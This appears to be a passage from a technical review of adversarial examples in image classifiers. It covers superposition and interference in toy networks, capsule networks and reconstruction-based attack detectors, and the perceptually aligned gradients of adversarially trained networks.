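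Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide part of the effect, because sparser inputs leave fewer active ReLUs for a gradient attack to use.

In their second experiment, Gorton and Lewis kept the data the same and changed the training. Networks trained on equal parts of clean and perturbed inputs became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In a pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap between features was half as large after adversarial training. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

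Adversarial training doesn't easily remove superposition altogether. Elhage and colleagues had to use perturbations 80% as long as the input to do so.

### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) studies the cause of this effect in the same kind of network, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Adversarially trained networks stopped representing some features altogether, instead of keeping every feature and rearranging the directions. Elimadi tested four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, chosen because adversarial training consistently drops more features than standard training in this range.

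Elimadi then built a dataset with strong and weak features, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6.0 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The weak features represented the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is exact, but the design makes it likely. The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, which depends mainly on the strong features. By a rough calculation, this is five to eight times the value of an active weak feature, so an attacker could easily hide or reverse one. Because the loss squares the errors, losing a weak feature also adds only about 1/900 as much to the loss as losing a strong one of the same sparsity.

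The networks also rebuild their inputs instead of predicting labels, so no feature is useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, which requires correlation with a label. Elimadi describes the dataset as an approximation for this reason. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding features that the attack can overwhelm, but it doesn't show that this happens in image classifiers.

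### Predicting attacks and their transfer

Stevinson and colleagues moved from reconstructing features to classifying inputs. Each of their artificial inputs contains evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m dimensions, where m is less than k, and then computes the class scores. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

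The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula. The average cosine between them was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This match is limited evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, so a gradient attack should match it whether or not the classes overlap.

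The experiments that varied the amount of overlap are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell steadily as the classes became more crowded. The table gives robust accuracy at ε = 0.2.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
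|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, so crowding may not account for the whole decline. In a more specific test, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged, as the formula predicts.

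The theory also predicts when perturbations should transfer. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change the angles between them, so two networks that differ only by a rotation have the same worst perturbations, while networks that arrange the features differently have different ones. Suppose a second network places the five pentagon features in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. The perturbation in the first table raises the first network's readout of feature 1 by 0.65 but lowers the second network's by 0.25.

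Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions, using datasets with different correlations. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When evidence for certain pairs of classes tended to appear together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring and evidence for neighbouring classes often appeared together, nearly all the networks learned the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

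Interference gives a more specific reason why adversarial perturbations transfer between networks than the idea that the networks learn the same features. Two networks can represent exactly the same features and still be vulnerable to different perturbations if they arrange those features differently. Correlations in the data determine how similar the arrangements are.

### Evidence from image classifiers

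Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of small patches) with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they used the gradients at the original image to calculate how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score. They compared these pushes with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between class directions, leaving out the original and target classes.

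On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Strong weight decay had a similar effect in networks without a narrow layer, reducing the number of dimensions they effectively used from 29 to 6 and raising the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

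These correlations follow partly from how the scores are computed. If every class score is a weighted sum of the same two numbers, the scores of classes with similar weights must rise and fall together under any perturbation. A high correlation therefore shows that overlap affects how an attack changes other classes' scores, but not that overlap makes the network easier to fool.

Robust accuracy, a more direct test, hardly changed. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

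Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity doesn't explain the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy while robust accuracy stayed low. But according to the same figures, removing most of the overlap between class directions doesn't make an image classifier robust. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers or from another cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

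Measuring superposition in the earlier layers is difficult because nobody has a list of their features. Researchers estimate these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In their third experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

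Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that robust networks use less superposition, and say they can't think of another explanation. But activations that vary along fewer dimensions would also be easier to reconstruct, even if the features were just as crowded within those dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also points to untested confounding factors that weaken the link between this measure and the number of features.

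Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active. In the last stage of ResNet-18, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 for images perturbed with the one-step gradient sign attack, and 351 for images perturbed with PGD. The PGD result fits the idea that attacks activate many interfering features, but an autoencoder might also use more directions to describe any unfamiliar activations.

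Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can have the opposite effect. They calculated each autoencoder direction's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and defined the effective number of features as

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

If four directions have equal shares of the activation, F = 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. In toy models with known features, estimates made this way correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights.

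Adversarial training sometimes increases F, although it should always reduce F if superposition caused vulnerability. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, F grew to as much as twice its original value with two classes and fell by up to 60% with ten. Larger networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but grew up to fourfold in the later ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and otherwise removes them.

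This contradicts the simplest version of the superposition account, but it doesn't rule out a version based on the arrangement of features. F measures how evenly a network spreads its activity over many directions, not the angles between them, so a network could use more features and still arrange them in a way that is harder to attack. Bereska and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and suggest limiting superposition directly and then measuring robustness.

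Changing sparsity or the number of dimensions in a toy model changes its vulnerability, which is causal evidence that interference can make a network vulnerable. In standard image networks, researchers have changed robustness and looked for signs of superposition, but they can't yet change superposition throughout the network without changing anything else. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability depends on it.

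### Fragile patterns or overlapping storage

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, so its robustness depends only on the data and the perturbation budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that robustness depends on how a network stores the feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that gives it its own direction but fragile in one where it overlaps with other features.

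The two views are compatible if "feature" means the readout rather than the stored property. In the pentagon, x₁ itself changes by at most 0.2, but the network uses w₁·h, which can change by 0.65. This readout resembles Goh's contaminated feature, because the overlap hardly matters for ordinary images but an attacker can exploit it. Superposition explains why a network would have this overlap, since it lets the network store more features.

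The accounts differ on what would happen if a network had unlimited width. Wider layers would remove the interference, but a fragile pattern in the data would remain just as fragile and just as useful for ordinary images. The earlier problem with two Gaussian classes has only two features in two dimensions, and its most accurate classifier is still easy to fool, so vulnerability doesn't require superposition. The pentagon example shows that it doesn't require fragile patterns in the data either.

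Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition can also explain why networks learn from relabelled perturbed images, because the perturbations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. This works in the pentagon when the targets are random, because on average the perturbation towards a class raises the evidence for that class most, so a student can learn the right association.

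With fixed targets, the result depends on which target each class is given. If the target is the next class around the pentagon, the perturbation most increases the evidence for the class after the target. A student that learned to recognise classes from these changes alone would assign every ordinary input to the class before the correct one. If the target is two steps away, a student trained the same way would classify every ordinary input correctly. Real networks have far more features than the pentagon, so this example doesn't refute the explanation, but it shows that superposition by itself doesn't guarantee the result that Ilyas and colleagues found.

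Elimadi combines the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training first discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. If image networks work this way, robust networks could have less superposition as a side effect of dropping non-robust features, so finding less of it wouldn't show that superposition had made the original networks vulnerable.

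## Capsule networks and perturbations that resemble the target class

Most perturbations look like noise, but people can sometimes recognise the target class in those made for adversarially trained networks. The same is true of capsule networks, which have an unusual design, even without adversarial training. Researchers including the design's inventors take the resemblance as a sign that capsule networks use much the same visual features as people do. If they are right, the data alone don't determine the perturbation direction, because networks with different designs could train on the same images and differ in how much they rely on fragile patterns.

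### How a capsule network works

An ordinary unit in a neural network outputs a single number. A capsule is a group of units whose joint output is a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that an object or part is present, and its orientation describes properties such as size, slant and stroke thickness. The standard design comes from Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, it has four stages:

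1. Two convolutional layers turn the pixels into 1,152 primary capsules. Each outputs eight numbers that describe a small region of the image.
2. Each primary capsule votes on what every digit's capsule should output. Its vote is û = Wu, where u is its own output and W is a learned matrix for that pair of capsules.
3. Routing by agreement combines the votes for each digit and gives more weight to votes that agree.
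4. The combined votes form ten class capsules of 16 numbers each, one per digit. The longest one gives the answer.

For each digit, the network computes

s = Σ cᵢûᵢ, summed over all the primary capsules i

v = ( ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) ) · s/‖s‖

where cᵢ is the weight on vote i and v is the class capsule's output. The second formula is the squashing function, which keeps the direction of s but makes its length less than 1. A length of 0.1 becomes about 0.01, and a length of 3 becomes 0.9.

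Each primary capsule has ten weights, one for each digit, which start out equal and add up to one. After computing the class capsules, the network takes the inner product of each vote with the corresponding class capsule and adds the result to a running score. A softmax over the scores gives the new weights. Sabour and colleagues typically used three rounds of this.

Suppose three primary capsules vote on two digits, 7 and 1, and every vote has length 1.5. The votes for 7 all point the same way, while the votes for 1 are 120 degrees apart and cancel out. In the first round, every weight is 0.5 and the capsule for 7 has a length of 0.84. The weights on 7 rise to 0.78 in the second round and 0.93 in the third, which brings the capsule's length to 0.95, while the length of the capsule for 1 stays at zero.

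Training combines two losses. The margin loss penalises the correct digit's capsule if it is shorter than 0.9, and the other capsules if they are longer than 0.1. The reconstruction loss comes from a decoder, a small network that redraws the image from the correct digit's capsule, with the other capsules set to zero. This loss is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the image and the drawing, scaled down so that it doesn't dominate. The correct capsule contains only 16 numbers, so they have to capture the digit's general shape. One of them almost always controls the digit's width.

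On MNIST, reconstruction helped more than routing did. With three rounds of routing, adding the reconstruction loss lowered the error rate from 0.35% to 0.25%. Without that loss, three rounds did no better than one.

### Why a poor reconstruction signals an attack

After training, the decoder can redraw any new image from the winning capsule. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) used this to detect adversarial images. If an attack makes the network classify a 6 as a 1, the decoder draws something like a 1, but the image still looks like a 6. The detector measures the ℓ2 distance between the image and the drawing, and flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold θ. Frosst and colleagues set θ so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary validation images.

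Let D be the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the closest picture that the decoder can draw from the target's capsule. A perturbation of length r can reduce this distance by at most r, so the perturbed image is at least D − r away from its reconstruction. The attack can therefore go undetected only if D − r is at most θ. If r is small, this requires either a target class that already looks like the original image or a decoder that can draw the original image from the wrong capsule.

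Every undetected image therefore also lies within a pixel distance θ of an image the decoder produced from the target's capsule. If the decoder can produce only images of the target class from that capsule, an undetected image must be close to one of them. Evading the detector would then require some resemblance to the target, whatever features the classifier uses.

### An attack that takes the detector into account

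*Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compares a capsule network with two convolutional networks. All three have decoders, the same number of parameters and similar accuracy. One of the convolutional networks copies the capsule arrangement by dividing its last hidden layer into one group of units per class. The sum of each group is the score for its class, and the decoder receives only the winning group. In the other convolutional network, the decoder receives the whole layer.

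On MNIST, targeted PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 fooled the capsule network on 86% of images, and the detector flagged all of these successful attacks. It also flagged every successful PGD attack on the two convolutional networks, so capsules aren't necessary for detecting plain PGD on MNIST.

An attacker who knows about the detector can try to evade it. Qin and colleagues tested this with a reconstructive attack, which alternates between steps that make the target class more probable and steps that reduce the distance between the image and its reconstruction. The table compares this attack with plain PGD for the capsule network and the convolutional network with a decoder for each class's group. The budget was 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. "Undetected" is the share of all attacked images that fooled both the classifier and the detector.

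| Dataset and network | PGD, successful | PGD, undetected | Reconstructive attack, successful | Reconstructive attack, undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, capsule | 86% | 0% | 50.7% | 33.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 95% | 0% | 98.6% | 68.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, capsule | 55% | 10% | 53.7% | 29.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 89% | 28% | 78.1% | 72.0% |
| SVHN, capsule | 84% | 46% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
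| SVHN, convolutional | 99% | 90% | 99.0% | 97.9% |

The Fashion-MNIST figures for the reconstructive attack on the convolutional network come from the paper's full results. The main table lists 89.8% and 84.4% instead, which match the full results for a different attack.

The capsule network does better in every row, but its advantage under the reconstructive attack is mainly that it is fooled less often. On MNIST, the attack fooled the capsule network half as often as the convolutional network, while the share of successful attacks that went undetected was similar, at 66% for the capsule network and 69% for the convolutional network. On SVHN, nearly all the successful attacks on either network went undetected.

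The capsule network was not always the best at detection either. On Fashion-MNIST, when any wrong class counted as a success, plain PGD went undetected on 51% of images for the capsule network and 24% for the convolutional network.

Qin and colleagues argue that a network with sensible features should be more likely to mistake a shirt for a T-shirt than a bag for a sweater. On Fashion-MNIST, the success rate of attacks against the capsule network varied widely between pairs of classes and was higher for pairs that look alike. The rates for the convolutional networks varied much less and did not follow visual similarity. Frosst and colleagues had seen an extreme case, in which none of the attacked shoes were classified as trousers. However, both groups judged similarity by eye.

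They also looked at a random sample of undetected SVHN attacks that made the capsule network output "0". Many of the perturbed images looked like zeros. Qin and colleagues argue that such images are no longer adversarial, because a person might give the same answer. On this view, the undetected rates in the table overstate the capsule network's failures. They add that this resemblance is rare with convolutional networks, and conclude that capsule features are closer to the features people use.

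### Deflected attacks

In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Qin, Frosst and colleagues tried to strengthen this effect. They call an attack "deflected" if the perturbed image looks to people like the target class, so the network's answer is no longer a mistake.

Their new network has extra capsules for the background, which the decoder receives along with the winning class capsule. They also added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises the network if it classifies its reconstruction of an image differently from the image itself. This encourages the decoder to produce clear examples of the winning class.

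The detector now flags an image if any of these conditions holds:

- The image is too far from its reconstruction.
- Some other class's capsule gives a closer reconstruction than the winning capsule does.
- The network assigns the reconstruction to a different class from the image.

The last test depends on the new loss. In a similar capsule network trained without that loss, the test would have wrongly flagged 33.46% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

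Qin and colleagues tested their detectors on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed to evade them, using the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack fooled both the classifier and the detectors on 28.9% of images when the detectors wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary images. Two earlier detection methods had missed 97.8% and 98.4% of attacks designed to evade them.

For the human study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 1,500 SVHN images, five workers per image. Some images were unperturbed, some came from successful attacks on the capsule network that the detectors had missed, and the rest came from successful PGD attacks on a convolutional baseline. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255.

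The headline figures are for black-box attacks, in which the attacker can't see the network's weights and instead attacks a separately trained copy with the same architecture. People labelled 69.7% of the undetected black-box attacks on the capsule network as the target class, compared with 14.3% of those on the baseline. For the capsule network, the share was lower when the attacker had access to its weights.

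Qin and colleagues report that attacked CIFAR-10 images were much harder to identify than ordinary photographs but did not reliably look like the target class. They show one hand-picked deflected image for each class, made with a perturbation budget of 25/255, about three times the usual size.

### Where the resemblance comes from

The human study can't show that capsules caused the difference. The baseline had a convolutional layer in place of the capsule layer, but it was also attacked only with plain PGD, and no detector filtered the resulting images.

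Some of the images for the capsule network came from the attack designed to evade the detectors. This attack reduces the distance between an image and its reconstruction. If the reconstruction stays roughly fixed, each step that reduces this distance moves the pixels towards the image reconstructed from the target's capsule. The attack alone can therefore add the target's shape.

Filtering could also account for much of the gap. Even if only 14.3% of all successful attacks on the capsule network looked like the target, as with the baseline, detectors that passed those images about 14 times as often as others would raise their share among undetected images to 69.7%. This is possible, since the detectors caught about nine in ten successful PGD attacks on SVHN when the attacker had the weights, and they should pass images that look like the target.

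The filtering also makes deflection seem more common than it was. At most 37.0% of black-box attacks on SVHN fooled the capsule classifier before detection, so no more than about 26% of all these attacks could have produced a deflected image.

The convolutional networks in the earlier study are better controls because they had decoders and faced the same reconstructive attack. Qin and colleagues report that the resemblance rarely appeared in these networks, which suggests that the attack and the filtering are not enough to produce it.

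On SVHN, however, an attacker using the same method against the convolutional network had little need to make the images look like the target. Plain PGD fooled the network on 99% of images, and 90% went undetected without any attempt at evasion. Against the capsule network, only 46% went undetected, so the attacker had more reason to change the image's visible shape.

The comparison is fairer on Fashion-MNIST because the convolutional network's detector caught more than two-thirds of successful PGD attacks there. Frosst and colleagues used an earlier version of the reconstructive attack to perturb images towards "trousers", and found that only those made for the capsule network looked like trousers. The perturbation budget appears to have covered the full range of pixel values, so the attacker could have redrawn the images completely. The trousers result is the best evidence that something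 in the capsule design contributes to the resemblance, although it comes from a few pictures.

Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, help narrow down which part of the capsule design matters. They added parts of it to a convolutional network and measured how neatly the last hidden layer represented changes such as rotating a digit. Their score is high if rotation changes only a few of the numbers in the correct class's vector, and close to zero if it changes all of them about equally.

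| Network | Score for rotation on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Convolutional, decoder receives the whole layer | 0.0003 |
| Convolutional, decoder receives the correct class's group only | 0.0028 |
| The same, with squashing | 0.0325 |
| Full capsule network, with routing | 0.0031 |

Reconstructing from one class's group improved the score, and squashing improved it much further, but adding routing removed most of the gain. Qin and colleagues likewise found that capsule networks detected attacks on CIFAR-10 better when the decoder received only the winning capsule instead of all of them.

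Squashing might also explain why the reconstructive attack affected the two designs differently. Without squashing, the values in a class's group have no upper limit, so an attacker may be able to push the target's group far outside its normal range, where the decoder could produce something close to the original image. A squashed capsule always has a length below 1, which limits the images the decoder can produce. In the earlier bound, squashing would make D larger.

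These studies did not test this explanation directly. The obvious control is to run the same reconstructive attack on a convolutional network with squashing and a decoder for the winning class. Gu and colleagues built such a network but did not attack it, and Qin and colleagues' convolutional networks had no squashing.

Routing by agreement can't be the cause of the deflection results, because the networks in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* used only one round of routing. If the weights start out equal, as in Sabour and colleagues' design, one round gives every vote the same weight, whether or not it agrees with the others. The layer then acts as a linear layer followed by squashing. Gu and colleagues treat their convolutional network with squashing as equivalent to a capsule network without routing, so the deflecting network is only slightly closer to a full capsule network than theirs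 is.

### Do capsules use human-like features?

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, tested a capsule network as two separate classifiers, one that used its ordinary outputs and one that based its outputs on the reconstructions. They started from random noise and optimised each image until one MNIST classifier confidently labelled it as one digit and another labelled it as a different digit.

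Golan and colleagues generated images that the ordinary capsule classifier and other conventional classifiers would label differently. These images had more structure than usual, but people still mostly couldn't read them as digits. When they used the reconstruction-based version instead, the images almost always showed a recognisable digit, the one this version had chosen. The human-like behaviour therefore depended on using the decoder for classification.

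Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 820 images, most of them made in this way. The reconstruction-based version predicted their ratings better than the ordinary capsule classifier did, but two classifiers without capsules predicted them better than both.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best accounts for the input. The paper reports that most adversarial perturbations for this model move an image strongly towards the boundary that people perceive between the original digit and the one the model mistakes it for. A classifier therefore does not need capsules for its adversarial perturbations to resemble the target class in this way.

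The runner-up was a kernel density estimator, which compares an image's pixels with those of the training images for each digit. It learns no visual features, yet its images usually showed recognisable digits on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, people mostly couldn't recognise anything in its images. Comparing pixels is enough to produce recognisable perturbations on MNIST, so they are poor evidence of human-like features.

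The usual MNIST perturbation budget also allows large visible changes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes changes that made people see a different digit while staying within the limits that robust MNIST models were built to handle. The models' answers on these images no longer matched people's. A perturbation that uses most of such a budget can resemble the target class without revealing much about the features the classifier usually uses.

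In other tests, capsule networks seem less human-like than convolutional networks. Qin and colleagues used digits with added fog, frost and other changes that don't seem to affect people's performance. The capsule network misclassified 83.7% of the foggy digits, while the two convolutional networks misclassified about 66%. With frost, the error rates were 70.6% for the capsule network and about 37% for the convolutional networks. The capsule network's detector flagged all the images it misclassified in these two tests as unusual, but the network still couldn't classify them as people do. On many of the other changes, the three networks performed about equally well.

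### Are capsule networks harder to fool?

In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019) measured how large a perturbation has to be to fool each kind of network. They trained the capsule networks with the reconstruction loss but did not use a detector. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations from two attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. DeepFool accepts any wrong class and repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, which it estimates by treating the network as linear.

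| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, convolutional | Carlini–Wagner, capsule | DeepFool, convolutional | DeepFool, capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| SVHN | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Capsule networks look more robust than convolutional ones under the DeepFool attack on the first three datasets. But under the Carlini–Wagner attack, capsule networks were fooled by smaller perturbations than convolutional ones on every dataset except MNIST.

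DeepFool accepts any wrong class, while the Carlini–Wagner attack targets a chosen one, so DeepFool's perturbations should be no larger. This holds for the convolutional networks, but for the capsule networks DeepFool's perturbations were larger on the same three datasets. DeepFool must have missed smaller perturbations, so at least part of the capsule networks' apparent robustness comes from a weak attack.

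Michels and colleagues report that these attacks on capsule networks produced perturbations invisible to the eye, which is strong evidence against the claim that capsule features by themselves make perturbations resemble the target. On SVHN, perturbations with an average length of 0.60 were enough to produce a chosen wrong class. Qin and colleagues saw zeros in images perturbed with a budget of 25/255, which allows a length of up to about 5.4. The networks and attacks were different, but the comparison suggests that the resemblance appears when an attacker has a much larger budget than is needed to fool the classifier and also has to evade the detector.

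Capsule networks did better against universal perturbations, which were larger and easier to see for them than for convolutional networks on all four datasets. When Michels and colleagues plotted these perturbations in two dimensions, the ones for the capsule network and the convolutional network formed separate clusters. This could mean that the two designs are sensitive to different directions. But the plot seems to compare only one network of each kind, and perturbations for two separately trained convolutional networks might also form separate clusters.

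To study robustness to ordinary changes in a digit's position and shape, Gu and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits that had only been shifted and tested them on digits that had also been rotated, stretched or slanted. The original capsule network reached 79% accuracy, compared with 66% for the convolutional network that Sabour and colleagues had used as a baseline. A simpler convolutional network that averaged each feature over the whole image reached 94.11%. In a modified capsule network, routing lowered accuracy from 93.55% to 90.07%.

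The advantage that Sabour and colleagues reported therefore came largely from a weak baseline. Gu and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations because they thought the contest between attacks and defences made firm conclusions difficult. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) found that an attack designed for capsule networks cut the networks' robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 17.3% to 4.83% and also evaded the reconstruction detector.

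### Recent capsule research

Later research has also weakened the original argument for routing, which was that a network should determine separately for each image which parts belong to which objects. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) measured how much routing varies between images in a network with four routing layers. In two of these layers, an active capsule had on average fewer than two effective destinations among the 16 capsules in the next layer, so its route was mostly fixed once it became active.

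Capsule research in 2025 still used mainly small images. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) examines how the votes settle during the original routing procedure. In *MSPCaps*, Hu, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced repeated rounds of routing with a single comparison between capsules for fine and coarse detail. Their large model scored 92.88% on CIFAR-10, higher than the other capsule networks in their comparison but well below the best standard classifier's 99.5%.

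The belief that capsules are robust also persists. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) lists "inherent robustness" to adversarial attacks as a major advantage of capsule networks, though it adds that earlier ones struggled with backgrounds and texture. Hu and colleagues report that their large model is robust, but they tested it only with the one-step gradient sign attack and a ten-step version of it. These are weak tests for a design that has already appeared robust under one attack and failed under another.

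Hu and colleagues left out the reconstruction loss because it hardly improved accuracy. Their network has no decoder to constrain an attacker, so there is little reason to expect perturbations made against it to resemble the target class.

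## What robustly trained networks respond to

Adversarially trained networks produce recognisable perturbations more reliably than capsule networks do, even when the attacker has no detector to evade.

### Gradients that people can read

Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object, even though the researchers had only rescaled and clipped the values. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned.

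Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with perturbation limits much larger than those used in training, so that the changes became visible. The attacked images for standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for robust networks often looked like real images of another class. For robust networks, blending an original with its attacked version gave a smooth and plausible transition between the two classes.

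Robustly trained networks may rely on features closer to the ones people use because adversarial training forces them not to respond to small pixel changes, which people don't notice either. In a linear classifier trained to tell 5s from 7s, for example, adversarial training left weight only on pixels that differ strongly between the two digits, so an attacker gains nothing by changing any others.

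Shared invariance only partly explains what robustly trained deep networks respond to. It rules out features that a small perturbation can reverse, but many features that would survive one might still mean nothing to a person. Tsipras and colleagues call their experiments exploratory and judged the pictures by eye.

### Matching a robust network's activations

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the features inside a robust network are also more meaningful. It used the method that produced the robustified training set, changing a source image until its activations nearly matched those of a target image.

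When a source image was changed until its activations in a standard ResNet-50 nearly matched those of a target image, it still looked like the source. Two images that look unrelated to a person can therefore have almost the same activations. With a robust ResNet-50, the changed image looked like the target, even when the target came from a class that the network had never trained on.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the source image could change. A small change brought its activations close to the target image's in the standard network, but in the robust network this happened only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in adversarial training. Robustness within the training budget doesn't guarantee this result, because the activations could in principle change abruptly just outside that budget.

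Another test changed the input image to increase a single activation as much as possible. For robust networks, this produced a recognisable pattern, and its kind stayed the same across different starting images. The pattern also appeared in the test photographs that most strongly triggered the activation, so it wasn't just an artefact of the optimisation.

Style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, is a more practical test. The usual method adjusts an image's pixels until its activations in a trained classifier match the content of one picture and the style of the other. This works well with VGG, an older network, but badly with ResNets. Nakano (*Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, 2019) noticed that VGG had also learned the least from the perturbed images that Ilyas and colleagues made with a ResNet-50. If VGG picks up fewer non-robust features, matching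 its activations should change an image in ways that make more sense to people.

Nakano replaced the weights of a standard ResNet-50 with those of a robust one and left the rest of the method unchanged. The pictures were much better, nearly as good as those made with VGG, though slightly noisier. Nakano tried several settings for each network and picked the best picture by hand, so the comparison was informal.

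It also left VGG's success unexplained, because VGG's answers are only slightly more robust than a ResNet's. Engstrom and colleagues suggested in reply that the robustness of individual layers matters more than that of the final answer. For a layer with activations f, they measured

R(f) = E[ max over x′ near x₁ of ‖f(x′) − f(x₁)‖₂ ] / E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ]

where x₁ and x₂ are random images. R is the largest change that a small perturbation can cause, relative to the usual difference between two images, so a low value means a robust layer. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet, and these are the layers that style transfer normally uses to match style. When Engstrom and colleagues matched style with one layer at a time, the early layers of VGG and AlexNet worked and the later, less robust ones failed. Every layer of the robust ResNet worked,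 even the last.

*Rethinking and Improving the Robustness of Image Style Transfer* instead attributes ResNets' poor results to their residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and which VGG lacks. According to the paper, these connections produce low-entropy activations, which are unsuitable for style transfer. But Nakano's robust ResNet had the same connections as the standard one, so they can't be the whole cause unless adversarial training also changes the entropy, which Nakano didn't measure.

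### Sensitivity along and off the image surface

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a more exact mechanism. In it, as in the dimpled manifold model, real images lie on a thin surface. Following a gradient that points along the surface turns one plausible image into another, while following one that points off the surface adds something that real images don't contain.

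For a class score f and random noise u, they measure how much of a network's sensitivity comes from the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface, u_off:

ρ = E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ]

When the noise is very small, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately the inner product of the gradient and u. If each entry of u has variance σ², the denominator of ρ is σ² times the squared length of the gradient, and the numerator is σ² times the squared length of the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface. So ρ is the perpendicular part's share of the gradient's squared length. Srinivas and colleagues prove this as a theorem, but it only shows that low sensitivity off the surface and a gradient along the surface are the same property. They still have to explain why robust training would produce it.

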